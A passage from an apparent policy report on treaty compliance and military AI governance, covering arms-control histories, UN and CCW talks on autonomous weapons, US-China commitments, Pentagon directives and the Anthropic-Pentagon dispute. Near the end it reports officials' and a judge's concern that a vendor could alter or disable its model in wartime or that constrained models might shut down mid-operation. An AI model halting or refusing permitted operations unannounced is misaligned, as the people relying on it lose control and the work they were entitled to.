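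In 2020 the United States also left the Open Skies Treaty, which lets members fly unarmed observation planes over each other's territory. It objected that Russia had restricted flights over Kaliningrad and near the border with Georgia, and had refused to allow a flight over a military exercise. Russia left a year later. European members lost flights over Russia that they had wanted to keep. Those flights mattered more to them than to the United States, which has more satellites.

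The American exit from the Iran nuclear deal is much harder to blame on the other side. Under the deal, which took effect in January 2016, Iran shipped out most of its enriched uranium, took about two thirds of its centrifuges out of use and filled the core of a reactor with concrete. In return, the United States, European countries and the UN lifted sanctions. The IAEA repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the main limits. President Trump still withdrew in May 2018, saying that the deal ignored Iran's missiles and that its limits would expire too soon. Iran kept to the limits for about another year, then began to exceed them. The deal had capped enrichment at 3.67 per cent, but by October 2024 Iran had 182 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60 per cent, close to weapons grade. The U.S. Department of State judged that Iran was not building a weapon at that time, but found it in breach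 of its duty to account for nuclear material.

In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they would leave the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines. All five are democracies that border Russia, which never joined and has laid mines widely in Ukraine. Finland had destroyed more than a million mines to comply. The exits took effect between December 2025 and February 2026, after the six months' notice the treaty requires. Norway, which also borders Russia, stayed in, so neither democracy nor the Russian border explains the decision alone. Ukraine could not leave because a withdrawal has no effect while the departing state is at war. In July 2025 it announced that it was suspending the treaty instead, which the treaty does not provide for.

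States can also fall short openly by missing deadlines. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention had to destroy their stocks by 2007, or by 2012 with an extension. The United States finished on 7 July 2023, after long disputes over cost and the safety of burning nerve agents near towns. OPCW inspectors watched throughout, and nobody seriously suspected that the United States meant to keep the weapons. Russia, also late, finished in 2017. In March 2018, a nerve agent of Soviet design poisoned a former Russian spy in the English city of Salisbury. Britain blamed the Russian state, which denied it. The United States has since accused Russia of using chloropicrin, a choking agent, against Ukrainian troops, according to Shephard Media's *US accuses Russia of using banned chemical weapons in Ukraine*. If the British and American accusations are right, Russia complied less well than the United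 States, even though it officially finished destroying its stocks six years earlier.

### Missile limits between enemies

The INF Treaty worked well in its early years. By 1991 the United States and the Soviet Union had destroyed 2,692 missiles, more than two thirds of them Soviet, with inspectors present. The Soviets let American inspectors live beside their missile factory at Votkinsk and check what left it, and Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. START I, signed in 1991, extended inspections to long-range missiles and bombers.

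New START, which took effect in 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers each. Both countries' inspectors made all 18 of their permitted visits in the first year, according to the U.S. Department of State's *New START Treaty Implementation Update*. At a missile base, the hosts declared how many warheads each deployed missile carried, and the inspectors then picked one missile and counted its warheads. The U.S. Department of State's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) states that each side could check up to ten missiles a year this way. The hosts did not know which missiles the inspectors would choose, so any false declaration risked exposure even though ten was a small share of several hundred.

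New START required less openness than START I had. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* notes that Americans no longer monitored the Votkinsk factory, though Russia had to notify them 48 hours before each missile left. Kristensen (2017), in *New START Data*, reported that the United States had 1,393 deployed warheads in September 2017 and had just met the last of the treaty's limits. Russia also met the limits by the February 2018 deadline, but complained that it could not confirm that the American conversions of some bombers and submarine launch tubes were permanent.

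The United States and Russia agreed to halt New START inspections in 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia refused American efforts to restart them in 2022, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *The End of New START*. In February 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation, citing Western support for Ukraine, but promised to keep the numerical limits. The United States then withheld its own data and barred Russian inspectors. American officials were confident that Russia did not go far above the limits in 2024, but thought it might have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number for part of the year. They based this judgement on satellites and other intelligence, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. Without inspectors, the United States could still have noticed a large breach but could not rule out a minor one.

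New START expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the United States and Russia with no binding limit on long-range nuclear weapons for the first time since 1972. Putin had offered in September 2025 to keep the limits for another year. Trump called that a good idea but never formally replied, and on the day the treaty expired he asked for a new and better one. Six days later Russia said it would stay within the limits as long as the United States did, according to *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026). American officials want a treaty that also covers Russia's shorter-range weapons and China's growing arsenal. China has roughly 600 warheads and refuses to negotiate until the United States and Russia cut theirs.

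Trump, Putin and Xi discussed nuclear weapons together for the first time on 19 November 2026 in Shenzhen, and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. By December no negotiations on limits had begun, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). The United States and Russia could both expand their deployed forces quickly. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that the United States could load up to 800 nuclear weapons onto bombers, many of them within days or weeks, and that each country could nearly double its deployed force by using all its spare capacity. Russia's offer to extend the restraint therefore had some value even without inspectors, because a large increase would probably show up in satellite images. The United States, the democracy of the two, let the autocracy's offer lapse, although Russia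 had refused to restart the inspections that would have made the offer easier to trust.

### What separates the cases

| Case | Who was bound | Military value of what was limited | Ease of inspection | Conduct of the other side | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet germ weapons | Party-ruled autocracy | Uncertain | Hard, with no inspectors | United States had given them up | Secret violation |
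| Syrian chemical weapons | Autocracy under one family | High in a civil war | Easy at declared sites only | Rebels were outside the treaty | Partial compliance, secret violation |
| Iraqi nuclear programme | Personalist autocracy | High | Easy at declared sites only | Iran was a member, Israel was not | Secret violation |
| North Korean nuclear programme | Autocracy under one family | Very high | Easy at the reactor, hard elsewhere | United States was late with aid | Secret violation, then exit |
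| ABM Treaty, 2002 | United States | High | Fairly easy | Russia complied by then | Open exit |
| INF Treaty, 2019 | United States | Moderate | Harder once inspections ended | Russia had broken it | Open exit |
| Iran deal, 2018 | United States | Low, since it had promised to lift sanctions | Easy | Iran kept the main limits | Open exit |
| Landmines, 2025 | Five democracies | High if Russia invades | Moderate | Russia never joined | Open exit |
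| New START limits | United States and Russia | Very high | Easy until 2020 | Each side broadly complied | Limits broadly kept |

Military value only partly explains which weapons treaties states keep. Long-range missiles matter more to a great power than biological weapons do, yet the Soviet Union accepted limits on missiles and cheated on the biological weapons ban. Regime type cannot explain that difference either, because the same government did both. In the late 1980s Mikhail Gorbachev's government was destroying missiles in front of American inspectors while Biopreparat, its biological weapons agency, continued its work. The Soviet Union, the worst known violator, was also not a personalist regime, the type that Weeks and Chyzh found least reliable. In the 1970s it had a collective leadership that could remove its leader, and it built the largest secret programme on the list.

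Ease of inspection fits the cases better. The Soviet Union, Iraq, Syria and North Korea all complied better where inspectors could look. Russia developed the SSC-8 cruise missile after the INF Treaty's inspections had ended, as planned, in 2001. Inspectors might have missed it anyway, because cruise missiles are small and the treaty had never let inspectors search freely. Selection may also account for some of this pattern, since governments tend to accept inspections on weapons they are already willing to limit. Gorbachev, for example, wanted to cut missile spending. But selection cannot easily explain North Korea, which had to accept monitoring of its reactor as a condition of a deal and kept that reactor shut for eight years.

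The other side's conduct mattered only in some cases. Russia's breach helped to end the INF Treaty, and Iran gave up its nuclear limits after the United States left the nuclear deal. But American restraint did not stop the Soviet germ programme, and Iranian compliance did not keep the United States in the deal. A rule requiring human control of weapons is more like the germ treaty than the missile limits, because compliance with either is hard to check from outside.

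### Whether open exit is better for a partner

Democracies sometimes break weapons treaties in secret. In 2004 South Korea, a democracy since the late 1980s, told the IAEA that its scientists had enriched a tiny amount of uranium in 2000 without declaring it. The government said it had not known about the work, which it disclosed as it prepared to accept wider inspections under the Additional Protocol. The IAEA's board expressed serious concern but did not refer the case to the Security Council. No known breach by a democracy since 1975 has been nearly as large as the Soviet one or those of Iraq, Syria and North Korea.

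One reason may be that a large secret programme needs funding from a legislature and thousands of employees who might talk. Leaving a treaty openly is much easier. An American president needs the votes of two thirds of the Senate to ratify a treaty, but this requirement does little to keep the United States in one. George W. Bush and Trump both left treaties without asking for a vote.

Autocracies also leave treaties openly. In November 2023, Russia withdrew from the treaty limiting conventional forces in Europe and revoked its ratification of the nuclear test ban, according to the Arms Control Association's *Arms Control and Proliferation Profile*. The cases suggest that autocracies are more likely than democracies to cheat in secret, and that both leave when a treaty no longer suits them.

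Warning that a state is leaving a treaty helps a partner that can still respond. Russia had months to prepare for the end of the ABM Treaty, and years before American missile defences were of much use. The secret Soviet germ programme grew for well over a decade while other treaty members went without such weapons. But open withdrawal did little for Iran, which had given up uranium and equipment in advance and could not recover them when sanctions returned. A state that had slowed its AI development under an agreement would be in much the same position, because it could not get the lost time back when its partner left. It would be safer if both sides made concessions in small steps, so that neither had ever given up much more than the other.

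### Breaches that nobody has found

All these cases are well known because something went wrong or the stakes were high. Most members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty have never tried to build a bomb, and their compliance attracts no attention. A list of famous violations therefore makes states look less reliable than they are.

Undetected breaches bias the record in the other direction, perhaps more for some kinds of state than for others. Suppose autocracies commit ten secret breaches and democracies commit four. If outsiders discover one in five of the autocratic breaches and half of the democratic ones, because insiders can talk more safely in a democracy, each group will have two known breaches and the real difference will not show. The record could also exaggerate a difference, since Western intelligence agencies search harder for cheating by their enemies than by their allies, and the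 most detailed public list of violations comes from the US government.

How these breaches came to light is another reason for caution. The full evidence emerged through a senior Soviet defector, Iraq's defeat in war and the fall of Syria's ruler. No comparable event has exposed the secret military programmes of China or the United States, which is partly why their records look cleaner. Outsiders cannot tell how much of the difference this explains.

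New START shows that enemies can keep limits on weapons they value, and Syria shows that inspections can fail to expose a cheat in time. Neither case shows how often these outcomes occur, so the histories do not give a government in an assurance game the probability of compliance it would need.

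## What governments have promised and refused on military AI

No treaty limits military AI the way New START limited missiles. Since 2023, governments have endorsed voluntary declarations, voted on nonbinding United Nations resolutions, and issued short statements after summits. The United States and China both endorsed a declaration in 2023 but refused to endorse a similar one in 2026. Positions on binding rules have changed less. The United States and Russia have resisted them throughout, and at a Geneva conference in November 2026 they kept any promise of such rules out of the plan for further talks.

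### Declarations and votes from 2023 to 2026

The UN figures in the table come from the General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament and includes every member state.

| Date | Text | In favour | Abstained | Against, or declined to endorse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | REAIM summit, The Hague | About 60 | – | Israel |
| November 2023 | US-led Political Declaration | 58 by the end of 2024 | – | China, India and Russia, among others |
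| November 2023 | UN resolution on autonomous weapons | 164 | 8 | Belarus, India, Mali, Niger, Russia |
| September 2024 | REAIM summit, Seoul | 63 | – | China, India and Israel, among others |
| November 2024 | UN resolution on autonomous weapons | 161 | 13 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia |
| November 2025 | UN resolution on autonomous weapons | 156 | 8 | Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |
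| February 2026 | REAIM summit, A Coruña | 35 of 85 attending | – | China and the United States, among others |

The Netherlands started the Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) summits in 2023. The first summit ended with a short call to action for responsible use and more discussion, and both the United States and China endorsed it.

At the same summit, the United States launched its own text, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. It lists practices that endorsing states should follow, including legal reviews of new weapons, oversight of the riskiest uses by senior officials, training, testing, and the ability to switch off a system that misbehaves. The declaration bans no weapon and has no legal force. Most endorsers are American allies, but Israel, Ukraine and the monarchy of Bahrain have also endorsed it. The first draft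 asked for human control over "all actions critical to informing and executing" a decision to use nuclear weapons. Washington dropped that clause before opening the text for endorsement in November 2023.

The Seoul summit produced a more detailed document, which recommended 20 actions and restored the nuclear clause. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Palayer and Bruun, 2025) counts 63 endorsers. China, India and Israel attended but declined to endorse it, and the organisers excluded Russia over its invasion of Ukraine. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, Britain, France, Germany and Ukraine endorsed the final text, but the United States joined China in refusing it. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said that governments faced a prisoner's dilemma because they wanted responsible limits but feared restricting themselves while their adversaries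 moved ahead.

Austria led the first UN resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023, and a similar one has followed every year. Only Security Council resolutions bind states (Computer Weekly, 2023), so a government gives up little by voting in favour. The texts have become somewhat more demanding. The 2023 resolution asked the Secretary-General to collect states' views, and the 2024 one set up consultations in New York. The 2025 resolution urged the experts in Geneva to finish their draft with a view to negotiations, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025). Support in the committee fell by eight votes between 2023 and 2025. It recovered in 2026, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

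Small changes in these totals mean little, because much of the difference comes from which delegations were present. The full Assembly votes again in December, after the committee. *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA* (Podar, 2024) reports that support in the Assembly rose from 152 votes in 2023 to 166 in 2024, while support in the committee fell slightly over the same period. Botswana, Grenada and three other states account for the whole gap between the committee's 161 votes and the Assembly's 166.

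Several states have changed their votes on the resolution. The United States voted for it under Biden and against it under Trump, who rejects global regulation of AI. India opposed it in 2023 but abstained in 2024, while North Korea went from abstaining to opposing it. The states that abstained in December 2024 included China, Iran, Israel, Saudi Arabia and Turkey (Human Rights Watch, 2024). Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland, Romania and Ukraine also abstained, though none of them had done so a year earlier.

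The Netherlands has sponsored a separate resolution on military AI in general, which the United States and Russia both opposed in 2025. According to a United Nations transcript, the resolution had 63 co-sponsors when the Dutch delegate introduced it, and its main new proposal was three days of informal discussion in Geneva.

### The Geneva conference

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) has been in force since 1983. Its protocols restrict particular weapons, such as landmines and blinding lasers, and each protocol binds only the parties that accept it. The 128 parties decide by consensus, so any party can block a decision. They have discussed autonomous weapons since 2013, and a group of government experts has led the talks since 2017.

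From 2024 the experts worked on a draft that their Dutch chair revised during the talks. Support had grown for banning some autonomous weapons and setting conditions on the rest, but states disagreed about which to ban. According to Palayer and Bruun, most of the group, with Russia the notable exception, considered a weapon unlawful if nobody could reasonably anticipate or control its effects. The United States objected to extending this standard to weapons whose behaviour nobody can explain or trace afterwards. Pakistan and New Zealand wanted to keep autonomous weapons away from civilians and allow them to attack only objects. Germany, Israel and Britain opposed such fixed limits and argued that whether an attack is lawful depends on its circumstances.

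By September 2025, 42 states considered the draft a good enough basis for negotiations, and a year later more than 70 did (Automated Decision Research, *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026). The experts' final session in September 2026 nearly failed, with the US and Russia resisting on the last scheduled day (Le Poidevin, *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*, 2026). The group did agree on a text that defines lethal autonomous weapons, which Geo News called a first step towards treaty talks (*UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons*, 2026).

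At their Seventh Review Conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026, the parties then had to decide whether to negotiate a treaty. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding agreement by the end of that year. In a video message, he asked delegates for "clear prohibitions and restrictions" (Deen, 2026, *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*). Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 130 countries that supported binding rules and only about a dozen that opposed them (quoted in Edwards, 2026, *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*).

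Russia's first objection concerned the European Union, which attends CCW meetings as an observer and had used its speaking time to condemn the war in Ukraine. Russia demanded that observers speak only at the end of the day, and that their session stop if any party complained that a speech was political. Ireland called this "a prospective veto" over what observers could say (Løvold, 2026, *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty*). The United States and Britain also objected to the Russian terms. Two smaller CCW meetings the week before had ended without adopting an agenda, and Russia blocked the agenda on the opening day of the conference too (Arete News, 2026, *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty*).

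Once the substantive talks began, supporters of a treaty gave up one part of the proposal after another. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, follows the drafts almost hour by hour. He works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, so his judgement of the result is partisan, but the sequence of drafts is specific:

| When | What the parties would do |
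|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", a term few delegates understood |
| Friday night | Negotiate "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements" |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, about 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

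Russia objected to the word "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and neither appeared in the last version. The head of its delegation reportedly said that Moscow had not authorized him to agree to any negotiations. Some delegates thought this was a tactic. In diplomacy, "negotiate" implies that the parties intend to reach an agreement, usually a treaty, whereas states can "elaborate" a text for years without accepting that it should bind them.

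Jurist reports that the expert group will work on the instrument in 2027 and 2028, and that states will decide only when drafting ends whether it becomes a binding protocol or a voluntary framework. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the conference's outcome a "significant achievement" and also a glass half full or half empty, according to the Associated Press's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted that the conference had not agreed on a clear mandate for a treaty. The experts' new task is some progress, because they previously had only to formulate elements of an instrument and must now try to write one, but Russia and the United States can each still block the result.

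The United States opposed binding rules, saying it preferred voluntary norms, although nine months earlier it had refused the voluntary text in A Coruña. Russia also opposed them, arguing that the existing laws of war already cover autonomous weapons. The Jerusalem Post's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* reports that Israel was opposed too and that around 100 countries were in favour.

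Løvold's account of the drafting does not mention China, Iran or Ukraine, but their wider records are public. China said in the same forum in 2018 that it would support a ban on the use of fully autonomous weapons. But it defined these as weapons that can't be stopped once started and that learn in ways that exceed their makers' expectations. Few armies would want such a weapon, so the ban would restrict little. Iran and North Korea have never joined the CCW, so they could not block the mandate and a protocol would not bind them. Ukraine, which is a party, abstained on the UN resolution in 2024 and has endorsed voluntary principles that leave it free to use autonomous drones.

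European governments disagreed with each other. Austria, Belgium and Ireland sponsored the treaty proposal. Germany and Britain had resisted strict limits in the expert talks, and Poland and the Baltic states had abstained at the UN.

A CCW protocol binds only the parties that accept it, so Russia and the United States could have let others write one and then stayed out. They may have feared that a protocol would still make autonomous weapons look illegitimate, or that allies would press them to join. Campaigners now want to move the negotiations out of the CCW. Governments negotiated the landmine and cluster munition treaties outside it after giving up on it, and the Norwegian Red Cross has urged Norway to prepare to do the same for autonomous weapons. The United States, Russia and China never joined either treaty, and a treaty on autonomous weapons would probably start without them too.

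### What Washington and Beijing have told each other

Biden and Xi made the first joint commitment on military AI when they met in Lima in November 2024. The American statement recorded "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", and the Chinese one said much the same. This commitment covers less than the clause in the Seoul document that China had refused two months earlier. The Seoul clause said people should also control the steps that inform the decision, such as analysis of radar and satellite warnings. The Lima wording would allow software to carry out all of those steps and recommend a launch, as long as a person then decided.

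The next commitments came out of Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026. The United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and scheduled a dialogue on AI for November, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). China's Foreign Ministry also announced plans for a memorandum on communication between the two militaries in a crisis.

The two statements, both quoted in Lonergan's *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026), emphasised different things. The Chinese statement said that "AI must be kept under human control" and that the two countries could jointly prevent the misuse of AI. This goes well beyond nuclear weapons, but it does not specify who must do what. The passages Lonergan quotes from the American statement concern procedure: a dialogue, a date for the next exchange and a channel for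 incidents.

The White House said that Trump and Xi had agreed on the term "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese statement used "AI". Trump's officials use "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. If a later agreement used the term without defining it, either government could argue that the agreement didn't cover the simple software in a drone.

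The third commitment, on human involvement in military decisions, followed the meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The Reuters report on it gives Bessent's account but no Chinese text. In a single interview, he described the agreement in three ways. He said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and that no "major military operation" should start without human involvement.

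The same attack could satisfy one of these rules and break another. Suppose an admiral orders an attack in which 500 drones choose their own targets for six hours and nobody can recall them. The attack satisfies the third version because a human was involved in starting it. It breaks the first if each choice of target counts as a military decision, and it fails the test of human control because nobody can stop the drones. China's September statement used the word "control", while Bessent spoke only of involvement. Without a shared text, neither government could show that the other had broken the agreement.

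It is unclear whether the dialogue planned for November took place. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen, but the American statement had described an exchange under a formal dialogue, and the Reuters report mentions no separate session. The incident channel is also unproven. Earlier contacts between the two armed forces broke down when relations were bad. China cut off several military talks in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House, visited Taiwan. In February 2023, after the US shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart.

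### Confidence-building or arms control

Lonergan classes the dialogue and the channel as confidence-building measures, not arms control. Confidence-building measures are voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other and so reduce the risk of accidental war. She argues that these two would not slow either country's development of AI or change the balance of power between the two countries, and that they include no means of verification or enforcement. The United States and the Soviet Union made similar arrangements when they set up a hotline in 1963 and agreed in 1971 to warn each other immediately of any accident that might set off a nuclear weapon.

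She reasons that both governments see AI as a source of military advantage, and Trump has said that "whoever wins AI wins". Both also worry about how AI could affect decisions on nuclear weapons, and China warned in 2021 that military AI could deepen strategic miscalculation. Either can warn the other about an accident without giving up any capability, so they can agree on warnings while they compete. Lonergan adds that China also sees AI as a possible threat to Communist Party rule. The two governments may therefore mean different dangers when they talk about "risk".

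Her classification is a reason to expect less from the September agreement. In an assurance game, honest warnings about accidents could make each side more confident that the other is acting in good faith. In a prisoner's dilemma, they would prevent some misunderstandings, but both sides would keep racing.

The human-control commitments fit Lonergan's category less well. A hotline doesn't restrict any weapons, but an army that followed the Shenzhen understanding would have to do without software that starts an attack by itself. The understanding therefore limits conduct, as arms control does, but provides no more verification than a hotline. Lonergan published her essay two weeks before the Shenzhen meeting.

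### Regime type or military power

The votes on the UN resolutions seem to give only weak support to the view that democracies are more willing than autocracies to accept limits. V-Dem classes every state that voted against the 2023 and 2024 resolutions as an autocracy. But it counts about 90 autocracies, and only 32 of the UN's 193 members did not vote in favour in 2024, so more than half of the autocracies must have supported that resolution. In 2025 two democracies, the United States and Israel, joined the opponents.

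Military power fits the dispute over binding rules better. The United States, Russia and Israel, which all export advanced weapons, opposed such rules in Geneva. But power alone can't explain other countries' positions. Britain and France have nuclear weapons yet endorsed the A Coruña text. Mali and Niger have weak armies and voted no in 2023, probably because their military governments had turned to Russia for support.

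How soon a government expects to need the weapons also seems to affect its position. Five of the six European states that began to abstain in 2024 border Russia, and the sixth, Romania, borders Ukraine. These cases fit Risse's finding that smaller states support arms control less when they have a major power as a rival. Pakistan, however, argues for strict limits, while its stronger rival, India, has voted against or abstained. A weaker state may want a rule that restrains its rival if it doubts it could win an arms race.

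The US votes of 2024 and 2025 allow something close to a controlled comparison, because the country's military power hardly changed between them. V-Dem lowered its democracy score sharply in 2025 but still counts it as a democracy. The main change was the government, and the United States stopped supporting even non-binding texts. It had already opposed a binding treaty under Biden. The election therefore changed US support for non-binding statements on autonomous weapons more than it changed the US position on a binding treaty.

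### How much a vote predicts

Support shrinks as the commitment becomes more concrete. In 2025, 156 states voted for the UN resolution. At the Geneva conference, campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, according to Jurist, and only seven sponsored the proposal. The groups are not identical, since the UN has more members than the CCW.

Most of the states that voted yes have no advanced autonomous weapons and give up nothing by supporting limits, so their votes are a poor guide to whether they would follow them. The votes of states that do build such weapons are not much better. Human Rights Watch observed that many of the states that opposed the 2024 resolution or abstained had invested heavily in military AI, but so had the United States, which voted for it.

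A state gives up little by voting for a rule on human control, so its vote is weak evidence that it would keep the rule. Invented figures illustrate this. Suppose outsiders think there is a 50 per cent chance that a state would keep the rule. If 95 per cent of states that would keep it vote in favour, and so do 85 per cent of those that would break it, a vote in favour raises the estimate only to 53 per cent. A vote against lowers it to 25 per cent. Suppose also that 60 per cent of the states that would keep the rule would admit inspectors, but only 10 per cent of those that would break it. Agreeing to inspections would then raise the estimate from 50 to 86 per cent, above the two-thirds chance that a government needed in the earlier assurance game before it would restrain itself.

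A refusal can also mislead, because a government may object to the forum, the sponsor or one clause and still behave much as the text would have required, as the United States has done with the nuclear test ban. The United States voted against the UN resolution on autonomous weapons in 2025, and a year later said that it had agreed with China to keep humans involved in military decisions. None of the declarations, resolutions or understandings on military AI since 2023 calls for states to admit inspectors or give up weapons they already have.

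## How armed forces apply their own rules on AI

No inspectors check military AI, so outsiders have to compare the rules armed forces publish with what soldiers, companies, courts and enemies reveal about their conduct. The United States, Israel, Ukraine and Russia have all used AI in recent wars. China has published less about its rules than the United States has, and it has not fought a major war since 1979.

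### What the American rules require

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons, in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The directive defines these as weapons that can select and attack targets without further action by an operator once activated. Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but nobody has to approve each target. An officer who understands a weapon and sends it to find and attack tanks in one area for an hour can comply, even though software selects the tanks. This falls short of human control if nobody can stop the weapon during that hour.

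Under a 2023 Pentagon directive, senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons twice, before development and again before use, and the weapons must pass realistic tests. Some weapons are exempt from this review, such as supervised systems that defend a ship or base against incoming missiles. The deputy defence secretary can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need. The directive is an internal order, so the Pentagon can rewrite it without a vote in Congress, but must tell Congress about any change. The 2023 version was still in force in late February 2026, when OpenAI cited it in a contract with the Pentagon.

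Software that only suggests targets to a person is not an autonomous weapon, so it does not need this approval, but the Pentagon's broader AI principles cover it. *Code, Command, and Conflict* (Mishra, Pandey and colleagues, 2025) lists the five adopted in 2020: responsibility, equitability, traceability, reliability and governability. Governability includes being able to switch a system off. President Biden reinforced the principles with an executive order in 2023, which President Trump revoked in 2025. The revocation did not by itself repeal the principles, but Trump's replacement order put American dominance in AI first.

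On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every Pentagon contract for AI services. The order removed the limits that companies had set on how the Pentagon could use their models, leaving only the law and the Pentagon's own rules, including Directive 3000.09, which the order did not change.

### Targeting in the war with Iran

Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reports that the US military has confirmed using "advanced AI tools" in the war with Iran and said that humans make the final decisions. This is consistent with the American rules, but a human can make the final decision after studying a target for an hour or only glancing at a screen.

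The Maven Smart System grew out of a 2017 Pentagon project that used image recognition to find and classify possible targets. In February 2024 American officers told Bloomberg that such software had helped them narrow down targets for more than 85 air strikes in Iraq and Syria, and that people checked its suggestions. Researchers at Georgetown University reported the same year that an army unit using Maven needed about 20 people for targeting work that had taken more than 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

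Suppose 20 officers have to review 1,000 suggested targets in a 12-hour day. They can spend about 14 minutes of one officer's time on each. With 5,000 targets, they have less than three minutes. These figures are invented, but they show how human review can become less thorough without anyone changing the rule. To test what the military said about Iran, outsiders would need to know how long reviewers spent on each target and how often they rejected one.

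### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. The terms for military users allowed many uses, including offensive cyber operations, but barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic could not technically enforce these limits or see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention are in much the same position, because the treaty has no inspectors.

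In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of them but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Amodei, its chief executive, wrote to the Pentagon that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. He objected to surveillance partly because the law had not kept up. Agencies can lawfully obtain many separate pieces of information about a person, and AI can combine them for millions of people at once.

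Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He praised Claude and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other vendors had never raised them and would hold no veto over the Pentagon. He gave Anthropic until five o'clock on 27 February to agree. If it didn't, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, which lets the government exclude a supplier it considers a danger to security. He might instead use the Defense Production Act, which can compel companies to supply what the country needs, to obtain Claude without restrictions.

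Amodei refused, and on 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. The Pentagon and others had six months to phase them out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the company's designation as a supply chain risk and barred military contractors from doing any business with it, even work unrelated to defence. *Pentagon Labels AI Company Supply Chain Risk* (Liang, 2026) reports that OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon that night.

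Emil Michael, the under secretary who had led the negotiations, made the written case for the designation in a four-page memorandum dated 2 March. He argued that Anthropic could disable or alter its model during a war, that it wanted a role in approving operations, and that it had become hostile in the press. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received formal notice, he emailed Amodei about the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

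Hegseth had made the designation under two laws, and a company has to challenge each in a different court. Anthropic filed both cases on 9 March.

| | San Francisco | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| What Anthropic challenged | Designation under a 2010 defence procurement law, Trump's order to agencies and Hegseth's ban on contractors | Designation under a 2018 supply-chain law |
| First ruling | 26 March: judge blocks the measures for the time being | 8 April: judges leave the designation in force for the time being |
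| Main ruling | 27 August: judge strikes the measures down | 25 September: judges uphold the designation, 2–1 |
| Next step | Government expected to appeal | Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin found in August that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, violating the constitutional right to free speech. She also found that it had denied the company a hearing before acting and had misused the procurement law, which Congress wrote to stop adversaries from sabotaging military systems. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque, and argued only that it could not trust the company. Lin did not believe that officials feared sabotage, partly because they were discussing work with Anthropic on its newer model, Mythos. She concluded that they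 had wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic for its 'arrogance'".

The judges in Washington based their reasoning on the needs of a military at war. In April they refused to suspend the designation, weighing the government's interest against a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company". In September the majority held that the Pentagon had acted reasonably. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas on the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail. At the May hearing, he said the current model's behavior hardly mattered because the military would soon need a different one, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

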